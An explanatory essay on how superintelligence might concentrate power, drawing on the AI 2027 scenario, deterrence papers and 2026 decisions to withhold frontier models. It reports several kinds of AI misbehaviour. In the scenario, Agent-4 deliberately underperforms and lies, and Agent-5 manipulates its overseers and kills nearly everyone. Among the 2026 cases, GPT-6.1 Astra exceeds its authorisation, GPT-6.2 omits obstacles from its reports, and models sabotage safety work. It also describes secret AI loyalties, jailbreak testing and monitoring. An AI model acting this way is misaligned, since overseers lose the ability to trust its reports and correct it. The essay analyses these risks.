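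People could also live on shares in AI companies. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that the English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those landowners stayed comfortable for generations, so people can lose power without losing everything. But most people today own far less than an English earl did, and a small shareholder has little say in what a company does.

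A loyal superintelligent adviser could warn people about all of this, but a warning only helps someone who has a better option. Suppose 100 firms can each save £10 million by replacing their staff, but each firm that does so reduces every firm's profit by £200,000, because the former staff buy less. A firm gains £9.8 million by replacing its staff, whatever the others do, so its adviser recommends it. If all 100 firms follow this advice, each saves £10 million but loses £20 million from the lower spending, so each ends up £10 million worse off than if none had replaced their staff.

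The same advisers would presumably notice that every firm would be £10 million better off if they all agreed to keep their staff. The advisers could draft the agreement and watch for cheating, which might be one of the most valuable things superintelligence could do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the gains from breaking the rules grow as automation becomes more valuable. Countries that held back could also fall behind those that didn't.

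That may be a little too gloomy, since many countries banned child labour while it was still profitable. But the campaigners had support from workers whom employers needed. An agreement on AI would be much easier to reach while wages still supplied 80% of revenue than after they had fallen to 10%.

A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this scenario together with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. It points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is weak because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and customers with money, and a long slump or widespread riots could cut off investment well before people became unnecessary. An interruption would give people more time, but it might not restore anyone's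 influence, because companies in a slump often want to cut their wage bills.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is, and there is no data yet that could settle the disagreement. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats a related outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

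### Whether giving everyone access would help

Drago and Laine doubt that good institutions would last if people had no economic value, so they want to spread technology that keeps people useful. A baker with a brilliant AI agent for her accounts and marketing could compete with a national chain. She would keep earning money and paying taxes, and the government would still need people like her. As long as people add something that AI can't, wide access to AI should slow their loss of influence.

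Having a personal agent would stop helping people earn a living once agents could do the whole job. If everyone had an agent that could do accounts, nobody would pay an accountant, and the accountant's own agent wouldn't give her anything to sell. Income would go to the owners of things that remained scarce, such as computing power, land and energy. Steven Adler objected to Mark Zuckerberg's plan on the grounds that employers would have agents too, and would use them to automate other people's jobs. Universal access would let employers all do this at about the same time.

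Keeping superintelligence from the public would slow this kind of automation, but whoever held it would need other people even less. Universal access therefore probably delays the concentration of power in a few hands, but lets institutions manage without most people sooner. To slow the whole process, people would need something they could still withhold after they had stopped being useful. A legal right to a share of the world's computing power might work, if they could get it while governments still needed their taxes.

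## The committee that holds superintelligence in the AI 2027 scenario

A small group of people might one day be able to grant everyone a share of the world's computing power. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a committee of executives and officials that commands a superintelligence. In "Slowdown", one of the scenario's two endings, the AI obeys the committee, which makes that ending a good test of the claim that whoever controls superintelligence runs the world.

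The scenario is a thought experiment with specific dates. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors made it as plausible as they could for such a detailed story, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. They wrote the Slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. They think it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

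### How the committee gets its power

The leading AI company in the story is an American firm, OpenBrain. By autumn 2027 its AI, Agent-4, does most of the company's research, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Then an older model detects that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using their intelligence to do the work badly. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this, and the public is furious. The White House also fears that OpenBrain has grown too powerful, so it puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

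OpenBrain's researchers cut off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement that has to reason in readable English. The replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its successors improve quickly, and by April 2028 the committee has a superintelligence, Safer-4.

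OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the delay. To make up for this, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies accept this in return for a place in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

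The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Its formal orders outrank those of the project's leaders, whose orders outrank everyone else's. The AIs must refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI, which is meant to stop members from using it to plot against each other.

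In May 2028, the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman but has instructions to make people feel better about AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that nobody tells the public about these instructions. By 2029, most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly, except on certain topics. This adviser is close to what Mark Zuckerberg promises, but a tiny group still commands the strongest AI.

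The committee mostly doesn't interfere with democracy. It gives both parties the same AI help in the 2028 election, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement can last, because voters will eventually notice how much power the committee has and ask for it back. The members would then have to surrender it or use the AI to end democracy, which would probably let them keep their power indefinitely.

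The scenario leaves open which they choose. In introducing a later project by the *AI 2027* team, Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which slightly overstates the Slowdown ending.

In the "Race" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 learns which evidence would make the committee trust it and which would make the committee stop it, and arranges for members to see only the evidence that builds trust. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then agree on a peace treaty that serves the AIs, and in mid-2030 the AI that replaces them both kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues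 think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In both endings, the committee has the formal power to say no, AI does most of the intellectual work, and the public gets a superhuman AI by mid-2028. The endings differ in whether the AI pursues what the committee wants. The committee has effective control in October 2027, when two members changing their votes would change the fate of the world. A year later in the Race ending, replacing the entire committee would probably make no difference.

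The claim that whoever holds a superintelligence runs the world fails if the holder controls it only in name. Even a holder with effective control might not be able to rule a world in which other countries have armies and AIs of their own.

### How much a few months' lead is worth

Whether a lead of a few months could be a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals together, depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer *L* months ahead is *L*/*d* doublings ahead, so it leads by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

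| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead makes a developer twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is why people who expect recursive self-improvement worry so much about small leads. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind Agent-4. But if Agent-4 sped up research 70-fold throughout those two months, it would complete research that would have taken almost 12 years at the old pace.

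The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, but they may not. A rival that steals the leading model closes the gap immediately. Sabotage can also widen the gap. At one point in the Slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%, which would add about 0.4 months to the American lead every month.

Faster progress also doesn't give the leader more time. If the leader is four months ahead, its rival reaches the leader's current level in four months, whether the leader is then 2 or 16 times ahead. The leader has to make its advantage last before then, and much of that work is physical. In *AI 2027*, converting a tenth of America's car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month, and even a superintelligence has to wait for the equipment to arrive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report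 similar doubts from sceptics, who point out that even the most brilliant ideas require procurement and production.

Multiplying a country's capability by some factor therefore doesn't multiply its power by the same factor. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles, and its rival's defences would let 10% of them through, so 30 would land. If the rival makes its defences 16 times better, about two will land, and few presidents would start a war if it meant losing two cities. But if the defences become perfect, or an AI finds every missile before launch, the nuclear deterrent disappears. A sixteen-fold increase in capability could matter very little or decide almost everything, depending on whether it is enough for one particular breakthrough.

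*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names these two situations. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" wouldn't have to fear those either. An AI that could track every submarine might help a state move from subnuclear dominance to a strategic monopoly. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

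### Why the atomic bomb did not bring world rule

The closest historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly. Only the United States had atomic weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It was very powerful during those years, but it didn't run the world. Communists took over Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

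One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in 1948, and had to deliver them with slow aircraft. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Similar limits partly apply to AI. A developer can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips, but drones and robots take time to build. In *AI 2027*, the American robot army is still much smaller than the human armies when Safer-4 reaches the public.

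A bomb also can't govern a country. To rule the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world soon after most American soldiers had gone home. This limit applies poorly to a superintelligence, which could run a police force, write propaganda and manage a civil service. In the Slowdown ending, AIs coordinate the protests and drones in a bloodless coup that overthrows the Chinese government.

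Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the US government never ordered any. Most Americans didn't want to conquer the world. Generals and aircrews would have had to carry out the order, and voters would have judged the result. The committee in *AI 2027* could do without most of these people, so restraint would depend on a much smaller group.

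Finally, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, partly because spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Spies could steal AI too, but AI, unlike the atomic bomb, can help design a better version of itself. With a doubling every four months, a four-year lead would amount to a factor of 4,096.

In one respect, though, the holder of the first superintelligence would be worse off than President Truman. Truman's main rival had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both have them today. Truman's case shows that a monopoly on an extraordinary weapon doesn't automatically make its owner the ruler of the world, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that can also replace the people a ruler needs.

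### What rival states might do first

If governments believe that the first superintelligence will rule the world, they have a reason to attack it before anyone finishes building it. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this. They argue that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens every other state, because if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy.

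"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals will threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It suggests that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate, letting rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and building the centres far from cities. The rest of the strategy is to keep AI chips and powerful models away from terrorists, and to strengthen one's own country by making chips there and adopting AI in the economy and the army.

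If the threat worked, no committee would be the sole holder of a superintelligence. Buying up half the world's AI compute would surely look like a bid that rivals should stop. In the Slowdown ending, China considers war with the United States, but the two countries mostly hack each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it could do more than slow AI development. They also worry about escalation, because if AI projects became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

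The same two authors, now with Matthew Rendall, are unsure whether states would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

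Rendall and colleagues conclude that a country that races for superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war, or building something that nobody controls. In the last case, the AI itself might become the ruler that the country had hoped to be. They don't think China is clearly racing now, but they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Rendall and colleagues also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing, that a country with a healthy lead could spend some of it on safety. This is roughly what OpenBrain does in the Slowdown ending, when it gives up its two-month lead to build an AI it can trust. They reply that the plan assumes that China won't launch a preventive war and that Washington will care about safety once it is ahead. They would prefer states to share alignment research even with rivals. The United States did something like this in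 the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How a few people could take power at home

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. Rendall and colleagues accept this but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, look at how this could happen. Coups, like dictatorships, have so far needed soldiers and officials to go along with them. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

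- Leaders could replace people in the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but works for one person. If it then helped to build later AIs, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design.

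The proposed remedies are mostly meant to keep several people or institutions involved. Developers and governments would set rules against using AI to help with coups, and would train AI systems to follow those rules no matter who gave the orders. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest capabilities, so that each could use them to monitor the others.

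The Oversight Committee has some of these protections. The shared logs make it hard for one member to plot alone, and an AI that reasons in English has trouble hiding a secret loyalty. But these measures protect the members from each other more than they protect everyone else, because if the whole committee decided to stay in power, nobody outside it would see the plan in the logs.

Anyone who attempted such a coup would be gambling that the AI was aligned. A comment under *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong argues that people who use AI to seize power make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily ask other people to monitor it. If the AI then handed them power as agreed, this would be at least some evidence that alignment was working.

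### Whether the committee would rule its adviser

There is a good argument that the committee in the Slowdown ending is in charge. Mitchell Porter expects any such group to end up controlled by its own tools, but this one takes sensible precautions. It shuts down an AI it doesn't trust, accepts a large loss of capability to get one whose reasoning it can read, and uses each trusted model to check the next. Its decisions about the 2028 election also matter. A less scrupulous committee could have given the AI's advice only to the Vice President, whose opponent would then have had little chance.

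The argument is weaker for the period after Safer-4 arrives. Its safety case looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and the staff can only watch their screens while the AI tutors them, slowly by its standards. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that if the researchers had made a mistake earlier, they could not know until it was too late. The committee would then be in the same position as the committee in the Race ending, without realising it.

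Even if the AI is perfectly aligned, some of the biggest decisions in the story come from it. In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3, Safer-4's predecessor, how to deal with China. It gives him three options: hold back and fall behind, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal. He chooses to race. Five months later he accepts a deal that Safer-4 has negotiated with DeepCent's AI. Perhaps he gets what he wants, since the terms strongly favour the United States and he has always thought a deal possible if war came close. But the story doesn't show that a president with different aims would have got a different treaty.

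During the negotiation, Safer-4 describes its American masters as "not ambitious enough to realize their destiny". It expects to help them fill the universe with utopian colonies one day, although nobody has asked for this yet. Safer-4 may be right about what they will want. It also sounds like an agent Paul Christiano discusses, which acts on what its user would prefer after reflection. If the members would be horrified by the colonies today but delighted by them in 2040, after twelve years of talking to Safer-4, it is hard to say whether the idea was theirs or Safer-4's.

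The treaty also permanently takes some power away from the committee. Both countries switch to chips that can run only a new AI, Consensus-1, which must enforce the treaty despite any later orders or retraining. Once most of the chips are in place, even a unanimous committee would have to fight its own computers to break the agreement. Safer-4 reports all of this honestly to the White House, so the Americans know what they are signing. A country also gives up some control when it adopts a constitution, but it can usually amend the constitution later.

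The committee has a great deal of effective control in 2027 and an uncertain amount after April 2028. Its members could probably stop certain things, such as a rigged election, for longer than they could decide the world's direction.

### Whether the members would make a good future

If the committee keeps control, whether that is good depends on what its members want. People disagree about how much this should worry everyone else.

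One reason for optimism is that the committee could be generous while giving up very little. If superintelligence made the economy 1,000 times larger and the committee gave away only 1% of the result, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces now. Even fairly selfish people might do that to be popular. In the Slowdown ending, poverty disappears and people have a generous basic income, although inequality soars. Committee members also have families, friends and reputations, which an AI like Agent-4 doesn't. Scott Alexander preferred even an evil person in control to nobody.

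The case for pessimism is that such a committee might seize power or refuse to share it. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that some powerful people have no moral qualms about seizing power, and that others have done illegal or unethical things on their way up. If power spread more widely, a superintelligent investigator might uncover those acts, so even a member without much ambition could have a reason to keep power. The AI would also remove many of the usual deterrents to seizing power. It could offer a plan with almost no risk of failure and no violence, or one that kept elections but ensured that voters always agreed with the committee.

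People in the industry have had the same worry about each other. AI 2027 quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, to Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AI dictatorship, and he warned against creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

Money doesn't settle the hardest questions either. Someone has to decide who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and whether parents may use AI to make sure their children never lose their faith. The committee discusses whose interests the Spec should serve, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoids answering. An AI that plans for centuries will have to act on some answer, even if the committee hasn't chosen one. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the members to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's essay *The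 Abolition of Man*, who can shape all later generations as they please.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue for bringing in Congress because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and so might be safer than a single ruler. The strength of this argument depends on the members. Suppose a takeover needs a majority of a ten-member committee, or six votes, and each member independently has a 30% chance of supporting it. It then passes about 5% of the time, compared with a 30% risk from one such ruler. But if each member has a 60% chance of supporting it, it passes about 63% of the time, so the committee is no safer than a single ruler. Under majority rule, a larger body would make both results more extreme. Real members also wouldn't decide independently, because they would talk to each other, and a few ambitious ones might purge the rest.

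Selfish human rulers are hard to compare with a misaligned AI. The AI in the Race ending kills people because they are in its way, and it gains nothing from their suffering. A human dictator would probably keep most people alive, but he might also hold grudges or enjoy cruelty, and with superintelligent surveillance and medicine he might never lose power or grow old. People who think extinction is the worst possible outcome will usually prefer the committee, but those who think a permanent tyranny could be worse have less reason to.

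Kokotajlo's team would prefer to avoid this choice. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop superintelligence slowly, instead of one project racing ahead. This would give outsiders much more time to object to a bad committee, as long as the governments policing the deal did not become such a committee themselves.

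## AI companies that kept their strongest models from the public in 2026

In 2026, two companies had models they weren't willing to offer to everyone. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its full hacking abilities for a few testers, then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so these decisions are the nearest real example of a small group holding one in reserve, which means keeping it for its developer, a government or a chosen few. The models are far weaker than the one the committee commands in *AI 2027*, but the companies faced some of the same choices.

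### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company claimed that the model could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself, and that only the most skilled human security researchers were better at it. A criminal could use such a model to look for ways into banks and hospitals, but the people who maintain the software could also use it to find and repair the same weaknesses.

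Anthropic decided to give the maintainers a head start, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. Project Glasswing's members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. By early June, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries (Help Net Security, *Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

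Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. It describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The two differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. If a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 with the cyber classifiers switched off.

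Anthropic said it had always hoped to release these abilities widely once its safeguards were strong enough. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such tricks out, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

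Sometime after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models. The announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page mention export controls on Mythos 5 and say that the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved it. So for a while, Anthropic couldn't decide alone who used its model.

The restriction has since loosened. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations apply for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than before in early testing. Business customers could also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without going through the verification programme. But seven months after the first announcement, ordinary subscribers still couldn't use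 the model's full cyber abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cyber abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules that sorts dangerous AI abilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level for its model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

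By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release the model soon but reserve its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of "alpha testers". More defenders would get them later through Daybreak, a programme for approved security teams. OpenAI said it was doing this to keep attackers from using the model and to stop the model from taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

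The release began on 3 September with a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers were to get the model "in the coming days". The general public therefore waited about four weeks after the first warning, and the restriction on cyber abilities remained in place.

Access later became tighter in some ways. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a dedicated security model for Daybreak members. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, which says that at launch only a smaller group with separate approval would get a version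 that refused fewer cyber requests.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the model was meant to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. News emerged in late September that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

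This decision differed from the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted Mythos and Astra mainly because the models were capable enough to be dangerous if misused. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently didn't do what its users wanted, which is a failure of user alignment, and limiting access to trustworthy customers would not have fixed it.

The public never got GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after its cancellation. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most respects, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met when it reported on its work. That seems close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have judged it much milder in the new model.

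| Model | Who could use it at first | Main reason for the restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later roughly 200 | Attackers could misuse its cyber abilities before defenders had repaired their software | Nine weeks until a public version; full cyber abilities still restricted after seven months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying customers within days | Misuse, and harmful actions by the model itself | Four weeks from first warning to release; full cyber abilities still restricted in November |
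| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public users | It strayed outside its instructions and reported its work badly | Cancelled; a successor came out seven weeks later |

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly held back particular abilities. Anyone who could pay for Fable 5 got almost everything Mythos 5 could do in finance, law or software engineering, at the same price per word. A company that held superintelligence in reserve would probably keep those general abilities for itself, because strategy and invention would be worth more than hacking. The 2026 cases are therefore better evidence about how companies handle dangerous abilities than about how an elite would treat superintelligence.

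### How quickly everyone else catches up

A company that withholds a model keeps its advantage only until somebody else builds one as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate is for general ability, and the lag in a single skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter. At the average lag, a company that withheld a typical model for three months would have little advantage left by the time it released it.

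The gap between the leading companies was also fairly short. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The two companies used different tests, so the exact date OpenAI caught up is unknown. But according to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about even on Epoch's general index by November.

The same thing happened within OpenAI, where an ability that had seemed exceptional in September was in a cheap model by November. In a test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code on the target in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work released eleven weeks after Astra at a fifth of its price, succeeded in 50.5%. Infobae reports both results, which come from OpenAI. The company put safeguards on Sol as well as Astra.

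Withholding a model can slow rivals by denying them the answers they need to distil it. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and Fable has classifiers to detect them. A completely private model would be much harder to distil than Fable, though it could still be stolen.

If rivals reliably catch up within a few months, a company gains little by withholding a model unless it can use the model to do something irreversible first. A hacking model could hardly make that possible, but a system that improved itself quickly might, which is why *AI 2027* treats a few months' lead as a possible decisive strategic advantage.

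### Why companies want to release what they have

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their computers partly by selling access to their models, so an unreleased model is an expense. OpenAI says its new security measures in August brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic gave Glasswing members free usage that other customers might have paid for.

Both companies also said they wanted to release quickly. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too strict so it could release the model sooner and correct the false alarms later. In November, it cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text, usually parts of words). Eight days later, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 too, 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation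 of $1.25 trillion.

AI companies can sell access to models they keep from the public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. A bank may want a model more after learning that it is too dangerous for the public, particularly if the bank's competitors already have access.

OpenAI gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though its rival was selling a strong model. It also paused training for its most capable systems, then resumed with the models' internet access cut off. These decisions suggest that a company under this much competition can sometimes wait. But all three restrictions were short or partial, and the companies never had to choose between safety and a whole year's revenue.

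Superintelligence might end the pressure on companies to sell their models. A company sells a model today because customers will pay more for its work than the company could earn by using all of it in-house. Suppose a model could earn $50 billion a year from customers but $200 billion a year if its developer used it to run its own new businesses. The developer would have a commercial reason to keep the model, and investors who now push for release would push for secrecy. Mark Zuckerberg calls a developer keeping powerful models for itself "the most dangerous scenario", but the market may discourage this only while the models are fairly weak.

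### What companies do with models they keep

A company gains power from a model it withholds only if someone uses it. The main use is internal deployment, which means companies work with their own models before or without releasing them. The most valuable work they can give a model is probably research into the next one.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, published on 17 September, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But people still supervised the work that Claude led, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the company has an interest in an impressive result. Even if the rating is accurate, a model can lead a project without choosing its aim.

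METR, which independently evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the pace of the company's AI progress, though with many uncertainties, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

The advantage of keeping a model private depends on how much better it is than the models rivals have, so a doubling doesn't mean that the company's lead doubles. Suppose the best public model speeds up research by a factor of *p* and the private model by a factor of *q*. Keeping the second model private for *T* weeks then gains its owner (*q* − *p*)*T* weeks of ordinary research. This table uses invented factors and sets *T* to nine weeks, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

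| Public model's speed-up | Private model's speed-up | Extra research from nine weeks of sole use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 weeks |
| 1.2 | 2 | 7.2 weeks |
| 2 | 20 | 162 weeks |

With models as helpful as today's, nine weeks of sole use gives a company at most a couple of months of extra research. If a future model sped up research 20-fold while the public's sped it up twofold, the same nine weeks would give the company about three years of extra research, measured at the normal pace. So holding back a model hardly matters now but could matter a great deal later, even if companies never lengthened the delay.

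Using the model also gives it some influence over the people who hold it. A research manager who reads an AI's account of last night's experiments relies partly on that account to decide what to try next, much as the minister of transport relies on her department's briefing papers. GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its accounts more often than its predecessor does. If an account omits one, the manager may spend a month on the wrong idea even though nobody disobeyed her.

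OpenAI considers a worse version of this in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model could change the results of a safety test, produce bad training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, but if reviewers missed it, it could weaken the safeguards of later models. Axios reports that other models already played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, so a fault in one generation could affect how OpenAI trains the next.

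By the replacement test, the managers of the companies that made Claude and Astra still have effective control over what the research is for. If Anthropic's managers decided tomorrow to study batteries, Claude would presumably help them. They probably have less control over the thousands of small choices that determine what the next model is like, and those choices are hard to reverse once that model is training its own successor.

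### Limits on users do not limit the system

A list of approved customers controls who may give a model orders, but not what the model does while carrying out an order from one of them or from the company's own staff. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on outside systems without permission, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests* and reports from other outlets.

OpenAI now treats its models as a risk during development as well as after release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company tests a new model's alignment before staff may use it, isolates its research systems more strictly, and monitors everything models like Astra do internally. For GPT-6.2, it built a central system called Control Room that watches the models' tasks and can stop them.

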